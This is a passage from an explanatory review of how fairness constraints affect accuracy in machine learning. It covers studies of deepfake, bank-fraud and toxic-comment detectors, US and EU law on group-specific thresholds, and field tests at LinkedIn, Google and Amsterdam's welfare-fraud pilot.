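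The study also measures accuracy at a threshold, which cannot be converted to AUC. Every point on its frontier uses the same scores and so has the same AUC. An evaluator who measured the loss from fairness as the fall in that AUC would report no loss anywhere on the frontier, even where accuracy drops by several points. The closest equivalent for AUC is the xOrder experiment, where reordering finished scores did at least as well as two training methods, but that experiment covered far fewer models and did not unprocess them.

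More recent work has added more theory than experimental evidence. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention* (2025) adjusts the group error rates of a trained classifier to satisfy several approximate fairness conditions at once, such as equalised odds and demographic parity. FairPOT adds tests with AUC, but compares only post-processing methods with one another. A test as large as Cruz and Hardt's that measured AUC on image or text data would show whether their conclusion holds more widely.

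### When the law forbids group-specific treatment

All of these adjustments require knowing each person's group when the decision is made. Even the unprocessed models of Cruz and Hardt use a separate threshold for each racial group, which is illegal in some settings.

American employment law has the clearest ban on adjusting scores by group. In the 1980s the US Employment Service reported applicants' scores on a widely used aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group, which is the same adjustment as the percentile ranking used for demographic parity. Critics called this "race norming", and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban therefore covers both group thresholds and optimal transport when they are applied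 to those tests.

US lenders face a similar rule. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars them from using race or sex to assess creditworthiness and allows age only within limits. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), however, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS to take a defendant's sex into account, reasoning that this makes the score more accurate.

In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This permission does not settle whether an office may then apply different thresholds to different groups. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even where the premiums reflected real differences in risk.

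Supporters of group-specific repairs argue that a single threshold is not neutral when the same score means different things in different groups. In the eight claims, for example, raising B's scores corrected a mistake. Opponents reply that two people with the same score should not receive different decisions because of their race or sex. Correcting a mistake like the one in the eight claims is easier to defend than removing a difference in base rates. The percentile ranking removes that difference whether or not it is real, and the 1991 act does not distinguish between the two kinds of adjustment.

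An office that may not use group membership can still use a fairness penalty during training, as long as the finished model does not take the group as an input. It could also use Menon and Williamson's rule to adjust each person's threshold by the probability that they belong to the group, though a court might regard guessing someone's race as little better than using their recorded race. For predictions of a quantity, such as income, *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) describes principled methods for this situation as "largely missing" and derives one from optimal transport. Such an office cannot reach the frontier that Cruz and Hardt measured, so the relevant cost of fairness is the loss under the best rule that treats people with the same features equally.

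## Detectors of fraud, fake faces and abusive text

Detectors of bank fraud, faked faces and abusive comments look for something rare, and the people who run them act only on the highest scores. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) puts the fraud rate among bank account applications at around 1%, so a bank that classified every application as honest would be about 99% accurate. That strategy would score poorly on AUC, but AUC averages over the whole ranked list, so a fairness repair can worsen the ranking at the top while barely changing AUC.

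### Measuring the top of the list

*Partial AUC* is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate, divided by that rate so that its maximum is 1. With a limit of 1%, it is the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative from the highest-scoring 1% of negatives. The FairPOT tests used a different version, restricted to the highest-scored positives and negatives. *Precision at k* is the share of true positives among the k highest-scored cases, where k is often the number that staff have time to examine. Many detection studies report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%.

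Suppose groups A and B have 10,000 people each, with 200 positives in A and 100 in B. An office can investigate 300 people, the top 1.5% by score. A perfect detector finds all 300 positives. Demographic parity requires 150 investigations in each group, so the office misses 50 positives in A and investigates 50 negatives in B.

| Measure | Perfect detector | With demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
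| AUC | 1 | 0.9992 |
| Partial AUC, false positive rate up to 1% | 1 | 0.915 |
| Precision at 300 | 100% | 83% |
| True positive rate, A and B | 100% and 100% | 75% and 100% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0.5% |

The formula for demographic parity gives the fall in AUC. The new ranking puts 5,000 of the 5.9 million positive-negative pairs in the wrong order. But all 5,000 involve negatives near the top of the list, so partial AUC falls 100 times as much as AUC.

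Demographic parity also creates a gap in false positive rates where the perfect detector had none. Most of the studies below compare groups' false positive rates, because false positives affect honest applicants and people whose genuine videos a platform labels as fake.

### Faked faces

A deepfake is an image or video in which software has swapped, altered or generated a person's face. Ding, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions*, trained detectors on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of real and manipulated videos, and varied the weight λ on a fairness penalty. The penalty measures how far each group's scores must move to match everyone's. It is calculated separately for real and fake faces, so it pushes the detector towards equalised odds. The method also disconnects the 2% of channels in the network's last convolutional layer most closely tied to a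 person's group. The groups were two genders, four racial categories and their eight combinations.

Raising λ from 0.003 to 0.005 made the detector fairer but lowered its AUC, as theory predicts. Yet the finished model, which used a λ of 0.005, had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.927 for the same type of network (Xception) without any fairness method. The eight groups' deviations from the overall false positive rate added up to 20 percentage points, down from 36. The penalty alone, without the disconnected channels, raised AUC to 0.972.

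These results are compatible if a weak penalty improves the model and a stronger one reduces its accuracy. The cost should then be measured from whichever λ gives the highest AUC, even if that λ is not zero. The unpenalised Xception was clearly not the best standard network for these data, since ResNet-50 reached 0.943 without a penalty.

Whether a fairness constraint appears to reduce accuracy can depend on the choice of baseline. Ding and colleagues also tested their model on FairFD, a public benchmark for fairness in forgery detection, where its AUC was 0.703. This was 0.012 higher than the AUC of the unpenalised Xception but 0.028 lower than that of the best ordinary detector in the comparison.

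#### The same network with different fairness methods

In *FairReL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison by adding several fairness methods to one network. They trained it on FaceForensics++ and tested it on datasets with different people and manipulations. They used six groups, each a combination of gender and race, and set the threshold to catch 90% of the fakes in the FaceForensics++ validation data. The deviations in the table are again sums over the groups, in percentage points.

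| Method added | AUC, Celeb-DF | Deviation | AUC, DFDC | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.785 | 19.6 | 0.651 | 52.0 |
| Penalty on predictions | 0.784 | 18.9 | 0.649 | 50.8 |
| Adversarial training | 0.779 | 18.2 | 0.642 | 49.7 |
| Matching group averages | 0.788 | 18.0 | 0.660 | 49.2 |
| FairReL | 0.806 | 10.1 | 0.663 | 38.4 |

Adversarial training trains a second classifier to predict the person's group from the network's internal features, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. This lowered AUC by 0.006 to 0.009. The penalty on predictions hardly made the detector fairer, and it lowered AUC by less than 0.002, which is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of FairReL (up to 0.004).

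FairReL matches the groups' average features separately for real and fake faces, and only in the trainable part of the network. It also evens out differences between groups in coarse and fine image patterns. When Lu and colleagues matched the averages without separating real faces from fake ones, AUC fell by 0.034 on Celeb-DF and 0.038 on DFDC, and the deviations grew slightly. Separating the faces takes the true label into account, as equalised odds does and demographic parity does not. This is good evidence that the choice of fairness definition affects accuracy in image detectors too.

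The fairness figures for Celeb-DF are fragile because the dataset has only 30 test images of Black women. One extra false positive raises that group's false positive rate by at least three percentage points.

#### A detector that called every face fake

In *AI-Face*, Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024) released the first collection of over a million real and AI-generated faces with demographic labels. In *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026) used these faces to train detectors that treat six combinations of gender and skin tone alike. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between groups in either the true or the false positive rate.

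In a small-scale test, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.982 and a 17-point gap in false positive rates between groups. After the groups in the training sample were balanced and differences in false positives were penalised, the network classified every image as fake. The false positive rate was then 100% in all six groups, which eliminated the gap. AUC was still 0.939, because most fakes continued to score above most real faces. AUC alone would therefore have shown only a moderate loss of accuracy, even though the detector was useless at its threshold.

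Adding another penalty prevented the collapse. This penalty grows when rescaling the scores would improve the predictions for some set of groups, which makes the network less likely to give real faces confidently high scores. With it, AUC was 0.983 and the gap was 6.5 points.

Training on more images raised AUC to 0.994 and cut the gap to 1.5 points, compared with 0.992 and 9.6 points for the best earlier fairness method. These figures are probably somewhat too favorable, because Ezeakunne and colleagues seem to have used the test results to choose the model. They chose among saved versions using a weighted sum of four group gaps, and the winning value, 6.09, exactly equals the sum of the gaps on the test set.

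#### What AUC hides at low false positive rates

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairTalking-Bench*, tested balanced training data instead of a penalty. They trained each of four detectors twice on videos of talking faces, once with balanced numbers of people from 48 combinations of race, gender and age, and once with unbalanced numbers. The training sets were the same size, and every detector was tested on the same balanced set.

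| Detector | AUC, unbalanced → balanced | Fakes caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 0.9972 → 0.9999 | 80% → 98% |
| Xception | 0.9950 → 0.9998 | 88% → 99% |
| TALL | 0.9897 → 0.9992 | 68% → 90% |
| FTCN | 0.9900 → 0.9954 | 29% → 37% |

Balanced data also reduced the differences in false positive rates for all four detectors. If a platform screens a million videos, of which 1,000 are fake, and accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, Adapter misses about 200 of the fakes with unbalanced training and about 20 with balanced training. In both cases the platform flags about 1,000 genuine videos, and AUC changes by less than 0.003.

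The exact percentages are uncertain because the test set contains only about 300 real videos, so a false positive rate of 0.1% depends on the few with the highest scores.

#### Post-processing on images

Cruz and Hardt found that group thresholds on census data did at least as well as training for fairness, but they did not test images. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (Brown and Russell, 2026) compares the two approaches on OpenForensics, a large collection of real and forged faces, using 14 combinations of gender and ethnicity. An ordinary Xception detector had an AUC of 0.990. Four methods that train for fairness reached 0.993 to 0.996, with smaller gaps in error rates between groups.

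Brown and Russell chose a threshold for each group to raise accuracy for the worst-served group, but on the test data that group's accuracy fell from 93% to 87%, and 12 of the 14 groups did worse. Their preferred method adjusts each score with a small network that uses features of the face and needs no group labels. It raised AUC to 0.992, but the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates fell only from 0.207 to 0.203.

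This result shows that thresholds fitted to many small groups can fail on new images. It does not refute Cruz and Hardt, because Brown and Russell applied their thresholds to the ordinary detector and did not aim for equal error rates. Cruz and Hardt advise starting from the most accurate scores, whether or not the model that produced them was trained for fairness.

### Bank fraud

In account-opening fraud, someone uses a stolen or invented identity to open a bank account and spend its credit line. A false positive denies an honest person an account, and banks limit the false positive rate because rejected customers may go elsewhere. *Turning the Tables* (2022), which introduced the public Bank Account Fraud datasets, therefore sets the threshold at a false positive rate of 5% and measures a model's performance by the share of fraud it catches. It measures fairness by dividing the lowest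 group's false positive rate by the highest group's, so a value of 1 means equal rates.

A hypothetical bank shows how this differs from an AUC cost. It receives 80,000 applications from younger people, 640 of them fraudulent, and 20,000 from older people, 480 of them fraudulent. In both groups, the evidence for fraud follows bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and fraudulent applications average 1.8 points higher than honest ones. The most accurate score also takes into account that fraud is three times as common among older applicants. With one threshold and an overall false positive rate of 5%, the results are:

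| | One threshold on the best score | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest younger applicants flagged | 3.4% | 5% |
| Honest older applicants flagged | 11.4% | 5% |
| Fairness ratio | 0.30 | 1 |
| Fraud caught | 59% | 56% |
| AUC, if the bank re-ranks everyone | 0.907 | 0.898 |

Treating honest applicants equally causes the bank to miss 33 more frauds out of 1,120. AUC doesn't change if the bank does this with separate thresholds, but it falls by 0.009 if the bank ranks everyone by the evidence alone. The bank can't tell from either AUC figure how much more fraud it will miss.

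*FairGBM* (2022) builds fairness constraints into the training of boosted decision trees. Its real-world test used more than 500,000 applications collected over eight months. The goal was equal false positive rates across age groups. FairGBM was also one of the training methods in Cruz and Hardt's comparison.

A simpler approach is to train many ordinary models with different settings and choose one that is both accurate and fair. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) tested this on account-opening fraud, giving equal weight to fairness and the share of fraud caught. It reports an average increase in fairness of 111% for a 6% decrease in performance, compared with a search for performance alone. That increase would raise the hypothetical bank's ratio from 0.30 to 0.63. The approach requires no new training method, but it can only find fair models among those that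 ordinary training produces.

Studies from 2025 use different groups and fairness measures, so their results are hard to compare. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) still uses the ratio of false positive rates and applies it to age, income and employment status. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) compares credit card customers on different continents and argues that fairness criteria must allow for different rates of fraud. *GFLC* (2025), which corrects suspect labels in the Bank Account Fraud data, uses demographic parity.

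Requiring demographic parity had serious effects in the example with a perfect detector, but it has less effect when most of the people flagged are honest. Once the hypothetical bank has equalised its false positive rates, it flags 5.4% of younger applicants and 6.2% of older ones, so demographic parity nearly holds. As the detector becomes more accurate and the bank flags fewer honest people, equalising false positive rates comes less close to achieving demographic parity.

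### Abusive comments

Early classifiers of abusive text often treated words for minority groups as signs of abuse. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) found the word "gay" in 3% of toxic Wikipedia comments but only 0.5% of all comments. A model trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The researchers added harmless text containing such words to the training data, which reduced the false alarms. AUC on ordinary comments stayed at about 0.96.

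In 2019 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, ran a public competition to reduce this bias, with about 1.8 million comments from news sites. It used the measures of Borkan and colleagues for nine identities, including women, Muslims and people with mental illness. For each identity, it computed three AUCs:

- Toxic and harmless comments that both mention the identity.
- Harmless comments that mention the identity, against toxic comments from the background. A low value means false alarms about the identity.
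- Toxic comments that mention the identity, against harmless comments from the background. A low value means missed abuse.

The final score gave a quarter of the weight to overall AUC and a quarter to each of the three kinds, averaged over identities:

score = ¼ × [overall AUC + M₁ + M₂ + M₃]

M = [(x₁⁻⁵ + x₂⁻⁵ + … + x₉⁻⁵)/9]^(−1/5)

Here x₁ to x₉ are the nine identities' AUCs of one kind. The negative power gives the lowest AUCs extra weight. If eight identities have an AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.80, the ordinary average is 0.933 but M is 0.924. Raising the lowest AUC to 0.85 raises M by 0.011, so a team could lose almost 0.011 of overall AUC in the process and still improve its score. One weakness of combined scores is that the formula sets this trade-off without any estimate of harm.

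The winning entry combined several language models and scored about 0.947. Readers cannot tell from that score alone how much overall AUC, if any, the team gave up for fairness.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many harmless comments about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and missed hate expressed in coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. An audit like this can measure unfairness but not how much fairness measures reduce accuracy, because outsiders cannot compare a service with a version of the same model trained without those measures.

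### Guessed groups and changing attacks

Most of these tests depend on group labels that are incomplete or uncertain. Jigsaw had identity labels for less than a quarter of its training comments. *Fair and Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos* (2025) notes that demographic labels for images are expensive and often unavailable. Brown and Russell used a classifier to guess gender and ethnicity from each face. Wu and colleagues had people check such guesses, but had a whole batch relabelled only when more than 10% of the checked labels were wrong.

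Wrong group labels usually make a detector look fairer than it is. Suppose two equally large groups have false positive rates of 2% and 10%, and a tenth of the people in each are labeled as members of the other. The measured rates are 2.8% and 9.2%, so the gap appears to be 6.4 points instead of 8. A fairness penalty that uses the same labels also counts some people in the wrong group.

Fraudsters often change their behaviour to avoid detection, as *FAReL* notes, and new software produces new kinds of fake faces. Wu and colleagues tested 17 existing detectors, without retraining them, on recent talking-face videos, and 15 had an AUC below 0.72. The detector in *FairForensics* (2026) had the best results of those compared on four unfamiliar datasets, but its AUCs were only 0.60 to 0.63. Thresholds also carry over poorly to new data. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the threshold that caught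 90% of fakes in the original data caught about 60% in DFDC.

In the main test by Wu and colleagues, the real and fake videos showed different people, and the Xception detector had an AUC of 0.9998. When each fake showed the same person as a real video, its AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.52, probably because it had learned to recognise differences between the two sets of people. This drop of about 0.5 is far larger than any loss these studies attribute to fairness.

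Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Deepfake Detectors Can Generalize*, argue that fairness measures can help detectors detect new types of manipulation if training corrects for imbalanced data and limits what the model can learn about a person's group. Brown and Russell tested the resulting method, DAID, on a type of manipulation missing from the training data. DAID raised Xception's AUC from 0.58 to 0.62 but left the AUC of a smaller network, MobileNetV3, at 0.52. Brown and Russell's preferred score adjustment raised the two AUCs to 0.60 and 0.55 respectively.

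A failing detector can appear fair. In the same test, another fairness method applied to MobileNetV3 cut the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates from 1.07 to 0.22, the lowest of any method. But the resulting detector had an AUC of 0.51, so the gaps were small largely because it could hardly tell real faces from fake ones in any group.

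## Evidence from public programmes and live systems

Most of the experiments described so far split one dataset at random into training and test cases. An agency, however, must choose next year's cases using a model trained on earlier years, and a fairness repair that worked on the old cases may fail on the new ones. Some researchers have therefore replayed agencies' choices from past records, and a few organisations have tested repairs on live systems.

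### Four programmes replayed

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that cannot help everyone who needs it. Three come from the researchers' own projects with governments in Kansas, California and El Salvador. The fourth is hypothetical and uses public data from DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers ask for donations for their classrooms.

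| Programme | Outcome to predict | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections | Violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for pupils | Not returning to school next year | 25% | 10,000 | Pupils old for their grade, and others |
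| School crowdfunding | Project not fully funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 | Schools with more and less poverty |

Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision at k, where k is the number of places available, and fairness by the ratio of the groups' recall (true positive rate). They chose recall because the main harm in an assistance programme is failing to reach somebody in need. In a punitive programme, they would worry more about false positives.

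The test uses data in the order an agency would receive it. For an outcome that takes a year to observe, the researchers train many models on the January 2015 cohort, then use the January 2016 cohort to choose a model and work out how many places each group needs for recall to be equal. They retrain the chosen model on the 2016 cohort, apply it and the allocation of places to the January 2017 cohort, and check that cohort's outcomes during 2017. They repeat this over five to ten periods in each setting.

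Before any adjustment, every programme had a large disparity, ranging from 50% higher recall for white people in the jail data to a disparity of 250% among the pupils. The first test adjusted every model for one period of the jail data, and precision fell by an average of 0.0006, or less than one person on a list of 500. The standard deviation across models was 0.0087, or about four people.

The full test gave similar results. In all four settings, the precision of adjusted and unadjusted models differed by at most one percentage point. In the jail data, the unadjusted models reached white people in need 40–100% more often than Black people in need, and the adjustment made the two rates nearly equal.

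More elaborate methods brought no benefit. Rodolfa and colleagues combined the best model for each racial group, but this left larger disparities for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population. With so few cases, a model can look better than it is, so the method gave the group too few places. They also tried a model trained to equalise false negative rates, but its top 500 was no fairer than that of a model without the constraint.

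### Why the loss was so small

Equalising recall on a fixed-length list moves places from one group to another. The programme loses the positives among the people it drops and gains the positives among those it adds.

Suppose two groups each contain 2,000 people who will go to jail, and a list of 500 people includes 150 of them from group A and 100 from group B. Recall is then 50% higher in A. Suppose 50% of the lowest-ranked people from A on the list will go to jail, as will 48% of the people just below B's cut-off. Replacing 50 of these people from A with 50 from B removes 25 people who will go to jail and adds 24. This almost closes the recall gap and lowers precision only from 50% to 49.8%. If only 30% of the next people in B would go to jail, the programme would have to swap about 62 people to close the gap, and the list would include about 12 fewer people who will go to jail, lowering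 precision by 2.5 points.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the programmes they studied resemble the first case, because places are scarce and positives are common on both sides of the cut-off. In San Salvador, for example, about 75,000 of 300,000 pupils leave school each year and the programme has 10,000 places, so it is unlikely to run out of high-risk pupils in either group. The researchers expect larger losses in programmes with more places, or where a model predicts much better for one group than for another.

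The loss can be large even when the list is short. For example, the perfect detector with 300 places lost 17 points of precision under demographic parity. Equal recall is less strict in that case because it allows groups with different base rates to have different selection rates.

The measured accuracy cost also depends on the metric. A constraint on the whole ranking can lower AUC by several hundredths while barely changing precision at the top. AUC could not have fallen in this study, because group thresholds do not change the scores.

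The significance tests are weaker evidence than they may appear. Rodolfa and colleagues report p-values of 0.47 to 0.84 for the differences in precision, so the data are compatible with no loss but don't show that there was none. The pupils' data cover only five test periods. If the difference varied between periods with a standard deviation of two points, even an average loss of 2.4 points would not be statistically significant. The small size of the observed differences is better evidence, though one point of precision on a list of 10,000 is still 100 pupils.

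### Live tests at LinkedIn and Google

A replay cannot show how people would respond to a fairer list, because nobody used that list. LinkedIn tested how people respond to one in the search tool that recruiters use to find candidates. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the method and results.

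For each search, the tool finds the shares of men and women among all candidates who match the recruiter's criteria, and keeps to those shares throughout the list. If 40% of the matching candidates are women, the first 12 results must include four or five women. At each position, the tool adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate unless that would leave one gender below its minimum or put the other above its maximum.

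Geyik and colleagues present this rule as a form of equal opportunity because they assume that everyone who matches the criteria is qualified. If some matching candidates are better qualified than others, the rule is closer to demographic parity.

The test ran for three weeks in 2018 and covered hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half saw the new, representative ranking, and the others saw the old one, which ordered candidates by score. Results were representative in 95% of searches with the new ranking and 33% with the old one. Under the new ranking, the less favoured gender's share of the top 100 results was typically 99% of its share of matching candidates, compared with 77% under the old one.

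The business measures were the number of messages recruiters sent and the number that candidates answered positively. Both changed by no more than about 1%, with p-values above 0.5, and LinkedIn introduced the new ranking worldwide.

The company published only relative figures for messages and none for hires, although the underlying model ranks candidates by how likely they are to be hired. The number of messages may also barely change when ranking quality falls slightly, because recruiters can still write to a good candidate who appears a little lower on the page. The test is good evidence that the change did not disrupt recruiters' work, but weaker evidence that the ranking remained equally accurate.

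Beutel and colleagues at Google applied a training penalty to a live recommender system to help a group of items that made up about 0.2% of the total. A recommender normally learns users' reactions only to the items it shows, so its own past choices distort any measure of accuracy. For a small share of requests, the researchers therefore picked two relevant items at random and showed them in second and third place. They could tell from clicks which item a user preferred, and they randomised the order so that position didn't systematically favour either one.

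Half of these pairs were used for the penalty and the other half for testing. The penalty grows when the model's accuracy in ranking clicked items above unclicked ones depends on the clicked item's group. Without the penalty, in pairs with one item from each group, accuracy was 35.6% higher when the clicked item came from outside the small group. The penalty cut this gap to 2.6%, partly by reducing accuracy for clicked items from outside the small group.

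Beutel and colleagues report that overall user engagement was "neutral" in most of their live experiments, but they do not say what happened in the rest. They also withhold absolute accuracy figures and describe the group only as sensitive.

Unchanged engagement is weak evidence about the accuracy cost when the group is so small. If the group supplies 0.2% of the items competing for a place, only about 0.4% of random pairs contain one item from each group. Ranking an additional tenth of those pairs wrongly would reduce overall accuracy by 0.04 percentage points, which is too little to show up in most engagement figures.

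### Amsterdam's welfare model

With Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for a more contentious purpose, deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped to find more unlawful applications while investigating fewer people unnecessarily, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

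The most detailed analysis is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code through a public records request. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so city staff ran the newsroom's tests and returned the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, though Lighthouse Reports found the new results substantively the same.

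Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each fact contributed to the score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to employees who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

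#### The first bias test

In 2022 the city ran the model on about eleven months of recent applications. Staff then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. By this measure, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

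Lighthouse Reports compared several fairness measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show bias against non-Dutch applicants. On the fourth, Dutch applicants fare worse, because flags on their applications were more often wrong.

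Accuracy can also be estimated from these figures in the same way as for COMPAS. They imply true positive rates of 44% for Dutch applicants and 59% for non-Dutch applicants. The model therefore flagged Dutch applicants who warranted investigation about as often as non-Dutch applicants who did not. If "flagged" and "not flagged" are treated as a two-value score, the xAUC was 0.50, no better than chance, for Dutch positives against non-Dutch negatives, and 0.67 for non-Dutch positives against Dutch negatives. The AUC within each group was just under 0.6. Because the model was so weak, there was plenty of room to improve both its fairness and its accuracy.

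The city chose the false positive share to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly across groups. But equal shares do not give blameless people in each group an equal risk of being flagged. In these figures, 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. Wrongly flagging 15% of each group would therefore mean flagging 28% of the blameless Dutch applicants and 37% of the blameless non-Dutch ones.

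#### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to remove the bias by giving some training cases more weight than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled that way. The weights could be:

| Nationality | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
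| Western | 40 cases, weight 1.25 | 60 cases, weight 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 60 cases, weight 0.83 | 40 cases, weight 1.25 |

Each cell now counts as 50 cases, so nationality no longer predicts the label. The model is then less likely to rely on features that merely correlate with nationality, such as an unusual address history.

On the test applications, reweighting nearly equalised the false positive shares of people with Western and non-Western nationalities. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also closed. But the gap in the share of flags that were mistaken grew substantially, as did the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

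When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot satisfy all of these fairness measures at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in calling such side effects mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ.

In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny, according to the Pulitzer Center article. Measuring the accuracy lost to fairness would require comparing the model before and after reweighting, rather than with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports has published the city's counts for both versions, so other researchers can compare the two versions' errors at the chosen threshold, but they can't calculate the change in AUC, which covers all thresholds, from those counts alone.

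#### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had shown the same two biases when the city tested their decisions earlier.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations rose while the chance of finding a problem barely changed from the old process. In the city's final evaluation, as reported on its research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. During the pilot the model replaced the caseworkers' initial screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

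Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because problems were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. If half of the training cases but only 7% of new applications warranted investigation, and the cases were otherwise alike, an application scoring 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of warranting investigation. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations, but might not have removed the new bias.

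Some of the reversal may have been chance. If the 1,600 applicants included equal numbers of men and women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors. Repeating the earlier bias test over several periods, as Rodolfa and colleagues did, would have shown the city how much the gaps normally varied.

#### The decision to stop

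Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. He later told the council that he would have found a heavily biased pilot very difficult to justify. Project staff had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

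Some critics had opposed the project from the start. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, called for an end to it in March 2022. It argued that collecting so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, for example, exposed to discrimination. He also thought the city had not shown that it needed the model enough to justify the risk.

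Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers who had their own biases. That is a fair criticism of judging the model in isolation, but the pilot did not show that the model was fairer than the caseworkers. Nor did the pilot produce a reliable figure for the accuracy cost of fairness. Its main lesson for measuring that cost is that a repair that appears to work on one set of applications can fail on the next.

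### Cases that nobody investigated

Field evidence can reveal information that no benchmark contains. LinkedIn found that recruiters messaged about as many candidates after it added a fairness constraint to its rankings, and Amsterdam found that its caseworkers were biased as well as its model. But an agency usually learns the correct outcome only for the cases it investigates, so it cannot calculate some measures of accuracy and fairness from its ordinary records.

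Suppose an office investigates 100 of 1,000 applications and finds problems in 40. Its precision is 40%. Its true positive rate, the share of all problems that it found, depends on how many of the 900 uninvestigated applications also have problems. If 1% of them do, the rate is 82%, but if 5% do, it is only 47%. AUC also depends on these unknown outcomes.

The choice of fairness measure therefore affects how much an agency can check. It needs only data on flagged cases and the size of each group to calculate selection rates, the false positive share and the share of flags that were mistaken. Equal opportunity and equalised odds also require the outcomes of people it never investigated. Amsterdam's chosen measure does not require those outcomes, but it leaves blameless people in different groups with unequal risks of being flagged.

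Missing outcomes can also make a fairness adjustment appear to reduce accuracy more than it does. Suppose the old list of 100 cases contained 50 frauds, and a fairer list replaces 20 cases, including eight frauds, with 20 that nobody investigated. If the new cases contain seven frauds, precision falls from 50% to 49%. An evaluator who treats every uninvestigated case as honest would report a fall to 42%.

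This problem affects the four replayed programmes to different degrees. Schools record whether pupils return, jails record bookings whether or not anyone offered the person help, and DonorsChoose records whether every project reached its target. A housing inspector, however, can find a violation only by visiting the building, and San Jose cannot inspect all of its roughly 4,500 multiple-unit properties every year. The evidence of a negligible loss is therefore stronger for the other three programmes. Lenders, such as the online company Upstart, face a similar problem because they cannot observe whether people they turned down would have repaid.

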